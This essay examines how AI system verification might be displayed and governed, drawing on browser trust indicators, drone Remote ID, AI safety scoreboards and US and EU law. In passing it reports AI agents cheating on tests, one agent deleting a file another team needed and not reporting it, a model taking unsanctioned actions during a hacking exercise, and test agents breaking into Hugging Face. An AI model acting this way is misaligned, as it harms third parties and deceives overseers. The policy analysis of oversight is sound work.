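An AI system's own statement that it has been verified can't replace any of these. A provider can tell any model to write "I am independently verified", just as it can give the model a false name. Even an honest model can't reliably confirm its status, because it can't inspect the hash of its own weights from inside a conversation. A badge inside the chat window is just as unreliable if the model or the provider's page can draw it. The user's browser, phone or operating system has to check the status itself and show the result in a part of the screen that it controls.

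### The company name in the address bar

Web browsers have tested this kind of display on a very large scale. For years, a company could pay for an "extended validation" (EV) certificate, which an issuer granted after spending days or weeks confirming the company's legal identity. Browsers then showed the company's legal name beside the web address, in the hope that visitors to a fake site would notice that the name was missing.

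*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they would. The researchers work at Google, which makes the Chrome browser. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from a random 1% of users of its standard version and kept it for another 1%. Each group had millions of users in the main analysis.

| What users did on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
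|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Accepted an offer to fill in saved card details | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Left by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Started a download | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Opened the panel of information about the site | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The name drew clicks, possibly by accident because it took up so much space, but users gave their card details just as readily without it. The researchers also analyzed the 20 most visited EV sites separately. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found an effect at one site, where users visited about four fewer pages each when the name was hidden.

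The experiment imitated a fake site that was perfect except for the missing name. A missing name might still make people suspicious of a site with an obviously wrong address. People might also have reacted in ways Chrome didn't record, such as using a throwaway password.

Surveys by the same researchers make that hopeful reading less likely. They showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page whose address really belonged to tinyurl.com. When asked what site it was, 85% answered Google, and 13% identified the site from its address. How comfortable people felt about logging in did not differ significantly across seven ways of displaying the address, even though some made the real owner much more prominent. In another survey, with 1,242 people in the US and Britain, some saw the wrong country beside the company's name. At most 8% of any group mentioned it, and one participant who did notice wrote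 that "it seems legit."

People mostly judged the page by its familiar look and tidy design, which a forger can easily copy. The certificates could also be abused. Thompson and colleagues describe a researcher who obtained a genuine certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", and another who registered a second "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the real payments company and obtained a genuine certificate for it too.

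### Why Google retired the padlock

The padlock was a simpler sign. It meant that the connection between browser and site was encrypted, so nobody in between could read or change the traffic. In May 2023, Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* announced that Chrome would remove the padlock from its address bar. Google's 2021 research had found that only 11% of participants understood precisely what it meant, even though Google had redesigned it in 2016 to reduce the confusion. Many people thought it meant the site was trustworthy, but nearly all phishing sites use encrypted connections, according to the post, so they displayed it too.

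Google replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon and kept the warning for unencrypted sites. This works because encryption has become normal. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported it, but by 2023 over 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used it. When nearly every site passes, a warning on the few that fail is much more informative than a mark on the rest. Thompson and colleagues recommend the same approach for website identity, with warnings that interrupt people instead of quiet signs of approval. They cite earlier work in which fewer people clicked past better-designed warnings.

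AI verification is nowhere near that point. Most AI services have no status from an outside verifier, so a warning on every unverified one would appear almost everywhere, and people would learn to ignore it. For now, a warning makes more sense when a service that normally has a valid status loses it. The padlock's history is also a reason to avoid a general sign such as a shield or a tick. People are less likely to mistake a specific label, such as "This is model X, version 2", for a claim that the answer is correct.

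### The identity signal from drones

Small drones in the United States already broadcast a live status. Under FAA's *Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft*, the federal aviation regulator's rule on what it calls Remote ID, a drone with the equipment built in must transmit from take-off to shutdown. The FAA lists the minimum contents:

- a serial number or a temporary session number
- the drone's position, altitude and speed
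- the position and altitude of the control station
- whether there is an emergency
- the time

Anyone with a suitable receiver may pick this up, and FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Remote Identification Message Elements* treats it as public information. According to Rupprecht Law, a firm that advises drone operators, most personal wireless devices within range can receive it. But the drone's number doesn't reveal who owns it, and only the FAA and authorised agencies can match the number to a name. Police can ask the FAA for the owner's identity.

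The rule also requires the pilot to land as soon as practicable if the drone stops broadcasting. That is a sensible model for handling an "unknown" status, because the pilot neither ignores the missing signal nor shuts off the motors in mid-air.

The evidence that Remote ID works is weak. *Drones* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares the signal to a digital licence plate. The tribal, state and local police forces that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. Later, during a wave of drone sightings in New Jersey, the East Brunswick police department told Fox News that it knew of no FAA database for the purpose. The FAA had held off full enforcement until 16 March 2024, as DroneLife (2024) reported, so GAO was describing the scheme's first months, when drones were transmitting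 but the people who were supposed to use the signal didn't know how.

Drone identification also has technical limits. Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace* mentions signal interference and reports that the FAA had no current plans to assess a network-based version. The list of required contents doesn't include a digital signature, so a receiver relying on those contents alone couldn't tell whether a transmitter was sending another drone's serial number. An AI status signal would need a signature and a fresh nonce, which the drone signal lacks, and a register that the people receiving it can search.

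### Turquoise lamps on self-driving cars

Mercedes-Benz announced in December 2023 that California and Nevada would let it fit turquoise lamps to cars with its Drive Pilot system. The system drives the car on certain motorways at limited speeds, letting the person behind the wheel look at something else. The lamps, in the front and rear lights and the door mirrors, shine while the system is driving. California's permission covered test cars for two years, and Nevada's covered production cars from the 2026 model year.

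A police officer who sees a driver watching a film can tell from the car's turquoise lamps whether it is supposed to be driving itself. Everyone nearby can see the lamps without equipment or an account, and the colour avoids confusion with brake lights, indicators and emergency vehicles. But the car's own software controls the signal, and an onlooker cannot check it. A fault could leave the lamps on after the system had stopped driving, and somebody could fit turquoise bulbs to an ordinary car. The lamps also do not show how well the car drives.

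So far, too few cars have these lamps for accident records to show whether they make roads safer. Their main lesson for AI is that a signal can be very simple if it answers one question the viewer already has. A lamp on a telephone or video screen could similarly show that an AI system is speaking. The user's own device would still have to check that it is the approved system.

### Public scoreboards for AI models

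The AI displays that the public can consult today mostly report test results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and puts a measurement date on each chart. Three reports from mid-November include these scores, where lower is better:

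| Model | Chemical weapons safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological weapons safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test that uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs.

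Differences this large help an operator choose a model, but they are assessment claims and don't show whether a service is running the model that Gray Swan tested. Gray Swan has chemical safeguard results for 54 models and cheating results for only 20, so a missing cheating score usually means the model hasn't been tested for cheating.

Other scoreboards have the same limits. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The article shows the results from its launch on 1 December and refers readers to a leaderboard for "live results across the latest models". "Live" there means that the leaderboard is updated with new releases, not that anyone is checking the services people use. In July, the research group FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four models' safeguards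 and measured the cost of reliably breaking them. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A price is easier for a non-specialist to grasp than a benchmark score, though it will go out of date as attackers find cheaper methods.

A scoreboard could become part of a real status if each row included the hash of the model tested or, for a closed service, a signed record from the machine that answered the test questions. An operator's gateway could then look up the score for the model actually running.

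### The CE mark and the EU database

The European Union's AI Act uses both a seal and a register. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applications, must put the CE mark on it, which also appears on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe. For a system supplied only online, the mark can be digital, provided that people can easily reach it through the system's interface or a machine-readable code.

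The mark is the provider's declaration that the system meets the law, though many people would probably read it as a sign that an official laboratory has tested the product. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Where an outside body has to take part, its four-digit number appears beside the mark. Readers who know this convention can tell the difference, but few members of the public know it.

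Providers also have to enter most of these listed systems in an EU database. An entry includes the provider's name, the system's purpose, a copy of the declaration and any certificate from an outside body. The public can see most entries, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section, so people can't look up some of the uses that might interest them most.

The database has a "status" field, which shows whether the system is on the market or in service, no longer is, or the provider has recalled it. This would help somebody find out about a recall, but not about a recent change to the model's weights, because the Act requires a reference that identifies the system but doesn't require a hash of the model, and nothing connects the entry to the running service. Adding approved hashes to the entries would let software make that connection.

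### What polls say about demand

Americans tell pollsters that they want AI systems checked. Much of the detailed polling comes from Fathom, a US nonprofit that itself promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), private expert bodies that a government would authorise to check AI systems. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the idea and 17% a negative one. Few people will have heard of IVOs before the survey, so the result probably depends a good deal on how the question described them.

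A later survey included trade-offs in its questions. Forbes Tate Partners ran it online with 2,036 people between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 86% still called trust and verification important when the question added that verification might slow innovation. This is a better test than asking whether safety is good, but respondents could agree without giving anything up. Fathom reports that they split when they had to choose between requiring verification of children's AI products before launch and allowing a faster launch with monitoring afterwards.

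Both this survey and Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) asked whom people trusted on AI safeguards:

| | August–September 2025 | January–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 56% | 71% |
| Technology companies | 50% | 61% |
| Federal agencies | 42% | 51% |
| Elected officials | 35% | 37% |

Independent experts came first both times, and that ranking is more believable than the rise in trust. Trust in the first three groups rose by 9 to 15 points in about five months, which is a lot for real opinion to move, and a change in the wording or the sample may explain part of it.

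Pollsters without Fathom's interest in IVOs have found similar support for oversight. Gallup found that Americans prefer to keep rules for AI safety and security even if development slows, and that 60% distrust AI to make fair decisions. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a survey of 2,000 US adults, found very strong support for monitoring the most powerful systems, according to its abstract. None of these surveys tested whether people would understand a status if they saw one, and only 11% knew what the padlock meant even though it was popular.

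### One status, shown twice

This illustration is invented. The hospital uses an AI model to summarise patients' notes, and Laboratory Y verifies the service. Results expire after 80 minutes, and the hospital allows one extra hour of routine work when a result is missing. At 14:40, its staff see this:

| Claim | Result | Last check | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, version 2 (weights 41c9), is answering | Confirmed by Laboratory Y from a chip-signed report | 14:28; valid until 15:48 | Nothing |
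| The content filter is screening our requests | **Unknown.** Laboratory Y has had no signed record from the filter since 13:10 | 13:10; expired at 14:30 | Routine summaries may continue until 15:30. Read urgent cases yourself. |
| Version 2 is accurate enough for routine notes | Tested by Laboratory Y; it missed 4% of urgent symptoms | 12 October; covers version 2 only | A nurse must check every summary |

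A patient who opens a summary on the hospital's website sees this above it:

> AI wrote this summary and a nurse checked it.
>
> **A safety check on the AI system is late. Staff know about it.**
>
> Laboratory Y confirmed at 14:28 today that the hospital is using model X, version 2. This does not mean the summary is correct. If something looks wrong, you can ask a member of staff.
>
> The full record is on Laboratory Y's website under X2-41c9.

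The patient's version has no tick or shield, and it puts the warning before the reassurance. The search code leads to the laboratory's own register. A forger could still copy the whole notice and invent a laboratory, so the hospital should also publish the register's address somewhere patients already trust, such as their appointment letters.

If the missing record arrives at 14:50 and is in order, the warning disappears from both displays. If it shows that the filter is off, the second row changes to "failed", the gateway immediately stops sending notes, and staff write the summaries themselves.

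## Who may verify: the arrangements in law and in voluntary agreements

In the hospital example, Laboratory Y checks the model and signs the status. The example leaves out who chose the laboratory, who decided what it should check and why the provider let it in. Authority to verify consists of five powers, which different parties can hold:

1. setting the criteria that a system or its developer has to meet
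2. approving verifiers
3. obtaining access to the documents, staff and machines that a check needs
4. issuing the result
5. withdrawing the result when it stops being true

A provider that keeps even one of these powers can weaken a check. If it sets the criteria, it can name its own cheaper model as the approved one. If it controls access, the verifier sees only what the provider chooses to show. If nobody can withdraw a result, a model can stay "verified" after it has changed.

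The table compares a California law, a bill before the US Congress, a voluntary accord between six companies and the White House, and the two main parts of the European Union's AI Act.

| | California's SB 813 | US FRONTIER Act | White House accord | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Law, but using a verifier is optional | Bill | Voluntary | Law, with duties from December 2027 | Law, enforceable since August 2026 |
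| Criteria | A state agency sets them for verifiers, who propose their own tests | Federal rules, the developer's own framework and the verifier's plan | Each company's internal standards | The Act and technical standards | The Act |
| Approving verifiers | The agency designates them | A federal official licenses them | Each company hires its own auditor | National authorities designate them, but most providers assess themselves | The EU's AI Office does the work or appoints experts |
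| Access | By contract | A legal right to records, staff and systems | Not in the published dates | Documents and data, and the model if necessary | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model |
| Result | The verifier's audit | A report to the government and the developer | No date for finishing an audit | The provider's declaration or an outside body's certificate | The Commission's findings |
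| Withdrawal | The agency can end a verifier's designation | The verifier must report within 7 days that a finding no longer holds | Not in the published dates | The outside body can withdraw its certificate | The Commission can order a model off the market |
| Check of the running system | Not required | Not required; reports at least every six months | Not required | Not required; periodic audits where an outside body takes part | Not required; evaluations case by case |

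The five arrangements mostly deal with one half of a trusted status, the judgement that a system or its developer is acceptable. For the other half, none requires an outsider to check in real time which model is answering or whether its safeguards are on.

### California's optional verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating AI auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. An IVO may take payment from that company at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

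Each applicant for IVO designation proposes its own benchmarks, technologies and methods, and the agency doesn't have to write a single test for all AI systems. Two designated IVOs could therefore examine the same model differently and disagree. Working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, will help the agency identify standards.

The law doesn't require any developer or operator to hire an IVO, and it gives IVOs no right of access. A provider that dislikes one IVO's demands can switch to another or use none. Designation is not an endorsement of any AI system, and the agency must publish a prominent statement that its criteria aren't one either.

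Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarizing its standards and methods, along with any changes to its application and to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The report doesn't have to include audit results, so an IVO could fail a widely used model without the state learning of it from the report.

The agency will also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. These procedures apply to the verifier. The law does not require anyone to withdraw an audit if the provider replaces the audited model with a cheaper one, though the IVO could reserve the right to withdraw it in its contract.

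The audit may matter most in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The defendant can use it as evidence, and the plaintiff can argue that the audit was poor or covered a different version of the system.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given verifiers much more power. According to the official summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have had the state's Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified AI models and decertified any that stopped meeting their requirements, so they would have held both the fourth and fifth powers.

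Certification would also have helped developers in court. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. This protection was weaker than immunity, because the injured person could still win by proving the developer was careless. The presumption applied only if the model was certified at the time of the injury, so a court might have needed to know the model's status on that day.

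A later draft put a new state commission in charge. The final version gave the work to an existing agency and dropped both certification and the presumption. It mainly keeps the second power, approving verifiers, and nobody is required to use one.

Some drafts of SB 813 would have taken effect only if the legislature also enacted AB 1405, a separate bill for a state register of AI auditors. The enacted version has no such condition. A register records who carries out audits, while a designation means that the agency has judged an auditor's expertise.

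### Other states

California requires the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document setting out how they assess and limit the most serious risks from their models. A bill published by the New York State Senate would add rules on verifying that a developer follows its own framework. It defines a third-party verifier as someone, other than an affiliate, whom a large frontier developer engages to carry out this verification.

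Under that definition, the developer holds two of the five powers, because it writes the framework that serves as the criteria and hires the verifier. The verifier could correctly report full compliance with a framework that requires very little. A New York hospital also could not learn from such a report which model was answering its requests, unless the framework included a promise about model identity.

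Virginia has chosen to study independent verification, and Connecticut has chosen to run a pilot. Illinois has a frontier-safety measure, SB 315. The federal bill's sponsors want to replace much of this state activity with a national system.

### The federal bill and its licensed verifiers

Two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, lead the effort. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was long and also covered education, jobs and research. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers only the most advanced models. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes the bill as part of the same framework.

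Both texts define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and both would make the biggest developers hire a licensed IVO. They differ on several points:

| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
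| Developers that must hire one | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Deadline for hiring | One year after the law takes effect | One year after the first IVO with capacity for the work gets a licence |
| Regular reports | Twice a year, to the director | At least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer |
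| Notice that an earlier finding no longer holds | Within 7 days, to the director | Within 7 days, to the Under Secretary and the developer |
| Notice of an imminent catastrophic risk | Within 7 days, to the Attorney General and participating states | Within 72 hours, to the Secretary of Commerce |

The July bill would allow a faster response to an emergency but covers fewer companies and would start later. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due 180 days later, on 30 June. If the Under Secretary licensed an IVO that day, developers would have until 30 June 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year. Any delay in licensing would push these dates back.

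The criteria come from three parties. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, each developer writes its own framework, and each IVO proposes the methods it will use to judge whether the framework is good enough. The standard for that judgement is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a certain kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

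The bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of the failures that worry an ordinary operator. For example, a provider that switched a hospital to a cheaper model without telling it could harm many patients, one at a time, and still not meet the definition.

An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the plan turns out to be misleading, if the IVO departs from it in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The June draft also required revocation whenever a model the IVO had verified fell short on catastrophic risk. The July bill makes an exception if the IVO reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out that remedy.

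An IVO would have a legal right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its report would have to describe any material limit on that access. The developer would be allowed to impose narrowly drawn security rules.

The bill also requires a less demanding check of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They must hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor needs relevant expertise and can't have a financial interest in the developer, but doesn't need a licence. A developer in the top tier would need both the annual audit and the IVO's assessments.

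### When a verifier changes its mind

Supplemental reports are the bill's nearest equivalent to revoking a status. An IVO must file one if it decides, because of new information or a material change to a model, that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. Suppose it submits a favourable report on 1 February and reaches the opposite conclusion on 1 March. These are the latest dates that the bill would allow:

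| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March | If the danger is imminent, the IVO refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce |
| 8 March | The IVO sends its supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer |
| 15 March | The developer tells the IVO what it will do |
| 22 March | The IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough |
| 29 March | The developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary |

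The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the supplemental report. State attorneys general can request it, but documents that the Under Secretary holds under this part of the bill are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The developer must publish a redacted copy of each regular report within 30 days of receiving it. In this example, the next regular report would be due by 1 August, and the developer could publish the redacted copy as late as 31 August.

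A hospital relying on the published report could therefore still believe the favourable finding six months after the IVO had abandoned it. Even when nothing goes wrong, the latest public report could be about seven months old before a new one replaced it. The delay could be shorter, because the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time and an IVO can report more often. A duty to publish a one-line notice of withdrawal within a day would remove most of that delay without revealing any secrets.

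The Secretary of Commerce would have a stronger power, to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could challenge an order at a hearing and then in court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

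### Where the federal proposals stand

The June text was only a discussion draft. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

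In October, Politico published a confidential rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence under the bill, so the government would not have the power to approve verifiers. The government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary order a block and the developer challenge it afterwards. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides some state laws.

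If the law required no licences, verification could begin as soon as it passed, without waiting for a new office to write rules and approve applicants. But no official could then stop a careless evaluator from working by revoking its licence.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. The act would probably not block SB 813, because that bill puts no duty on developers, but it seems much more likely to block the New York verification bill.

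States could still regulate how organisations deploy and use AI. A state rule allowing hospitals to send patient notes only to services with a valid attestation would seem to be permitted, although a court might have to decide whether it in effect imposed a duty on developers.

The June draft would have barred state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but it expressly left alone state laws on activities after deployment. The bar would have expired after three years. States would have had a clearer right to require checks of running systems under the draft than under the bill.

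### The White House accord

While the bills were pending, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models on 29 September 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names the six companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord contained four commitments but no dates.

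The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

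The order of these steps is awkward because a company could hire its auditor a month before finishing the standards that the auditor would presumably check. Stan points out that companies have a date for hiring an auditor but none for completing an audit. A company could therefore keep every promise on time and still have no audit result in the spring.

Of the five powers, the companies keep at least the first two, writing the standards and choosing the auditors. The published dates don't establish what access an auditor gets, whether anyone outside the company will see the result, or what happens if the auditor later changes its conclusion. They also don't cover checks on running systems.

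The accord could still achieve something sooner than the laws. SB 813's criteria may not exist until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act may never pass, but six of the most important AI companies should each have an outside auditor by the new year. If those auditors publish their scope, access and findings, outsiders will be able to judge how useful the arrangement is, but they would learn very little from a press release that only named an auditor.

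### The European Union's two systems

The EU's AI Act is already law, and it assigns the powers differently for two groups of AI. The first is high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act states what these systems must achieve in areas including accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and technical standards fill in the details.

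Most uses the Act lists need only the self-assessment behind the CE mark. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. If the provider of such a system hasn't fully applied the official standards, it must have the system assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. AI in regulated products generally follows the product's existing assessment procedure, which may also involve a notified body.

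The provider usually chooses the notified body, which must be independent of the provider. The body examines the provider's technical documents and quality management system. It can obtain the training data and, where other methods aren't enough, the trained model. This is a much stronger right of access than an IVO has under SB 813.

A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for products. During that time the body periodically audits the provider's quality system, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the AI system stops meeting the requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so here too someone has to decide whether each change is substantial, and the provider is usually the first to know about changes.

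High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, and providers must monitor the systems after sale and report serious incidents. National authorities can investigate and ask for records. The Act therefore creates evidence about systems in use, but the provider produces most of it, and the Act doesn't require anyone outside to compare the running model with the assessed one on any particular day.

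In 2026, the EU amended the law to postpone these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The second group is general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers don't need a certificate from a notified body. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

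The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can ask for access through the model's API, source code or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

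One public authority therefore holds the powers over access, results and withdrawal, and it doesn't depend on the developer to hire a verifier. In this respect the EU's arrangement is the strongest of the five. But the AI Office evaluates a model only when it has a reason to, so it wouldn't routinely detect a later substitution of the model.

### Room for a check of the running system

Several of these texts would allow a verifier to check a running system, but none requires it. SB 813 requires the agency to judge applicants' abilities "with respect to an AI system or model in operation". The agency could reasonably read this to include verifying attestations or testing a live service from outside, and could add those abilities to its criteria before 2028.

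The June draft in Congress came closest to imposing a duty, telling the licensing authority to write criteria for requiring "continuous ongoing oversight" of large developers. The FRONTIER Act omits this from its equivalent list of rules, but it still describes the IVO's assessment as ongoing and gives the IVO access to the developer's systems. An IVO could include regular signed measurements in its plan, and would then have to carry them out or risk losing its licence for departing seriously from the plan.

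The bill's emergency orders would create a practical need for such checks. An order could let a model run only while specified safeguards are in place, and would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model too. To enforce it, the Secretary would need to know whether the safeguards were on and whether a model with a new name came from the restricted one. Signed records could help show that a safeguard ran or that one model was fine-tuned from another, but only if the developer's machines had been producing those records before the order.

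A smaller addition, a published hash of each model's weights, would help ordinary operators. A hospital's gateway, for example, would need the hash for its check. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, with summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but the required contents don't include a hash.

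For now, an operator can get this kind of check only by contract. The hospital could write the approved hashes into its agreement with the provider, name Laboratory Y as verifier, require the provider to supply attestations on request, and stop sending notes when the laboratory withdraws its status. It would then control most of the five powers without any new law. A single hospital may not have enough bargaining power to get these terms, since most large providers don't offer attestation through their ordinary APIs. A state government buying for all its public hospitals might have enough, and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set their own purchasing rules.

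## Whether the verifier can be trusted: payment, access, competence and liability

If the hospital's contract names Laboratory Y as the verifier, the hospital relies on the laboratory's word instead of the provider's. The laboratory needs income, access to the provider's machines, and staff who understand them, and it may be able to get all three most easily from the provider.

How much the verifier's trustworthiness matters depends on the claim. If the laboratory states that weights 41c9 are running, anyone with the same signed report can repeat the check and expose a false answer. A statement that the model is accurate enough for patients' notes is an opinion, and someone who hasn't seen the evidence can't tell whether the laboratory formed it carefully or chose it because it was convenient.

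### Six possible verifiers

A government agency doesn't depend on developers' fees, and the law can give it a right of entry. It is also freer to publish embarrassing results, including its own. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute itself disclosed the incident and no longer enables internet access as standard. The disclosure is good evidence of its candour, but the incident also shows that a public body can test carelessly. Critics usually object that agencies lack the speed and expertise to keep up with AI companies. An agency also answers to politicians, who may want a national company to succeed.

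A licensed private body can pay specialists market rates and learn from working for several developers. The government can take away its licence if it does the work badly. However, the developer it checks is normally also its customer.

The developer knows its own system best and doesn't have to show its secrets to anyone. But it has a conflict of interest, and it may not know what is happening. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

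Unlike other outside verifiers, an insurer that covers a developer's liability automatically loses money if it misjudges the risk. But insurers still know little about AI systems, and they care about harm only when it leads to a claim.

Non-profit and academic groups have no shareholders and usually want to publish, but they are small, and most get access only because a company agrees to it. SE Gyges (2026) flatly answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR, the non-profit evaluator, has too few staff, has only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and is socially too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some of those employees, ties close enough that an accountant might have to give up the audit.

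Users could also check for themselves. They have the strongest interest in the truth, and a provider can't bribe all of them. The statistical tests described earlier cost little to run, but few customers have the skill to run them, and a patient reading a summary has no way to run any test.

### The argument for competing verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", which combine some of these candidates. The government decides what outcomes AI systems must achieve and licenses private regulators to check whether the systems achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government holds the regulators to account for the results. The regulators can then revise their methods as the technology changes, without waiting for a legislature.

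*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a developer that earns a certificate is protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of the model. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), and Fathom turned the idea into model legislation. In Connecticut's milder pilot, a state department may approve up to five IVOs, and a certificate helps a company in court without fully shielding it.

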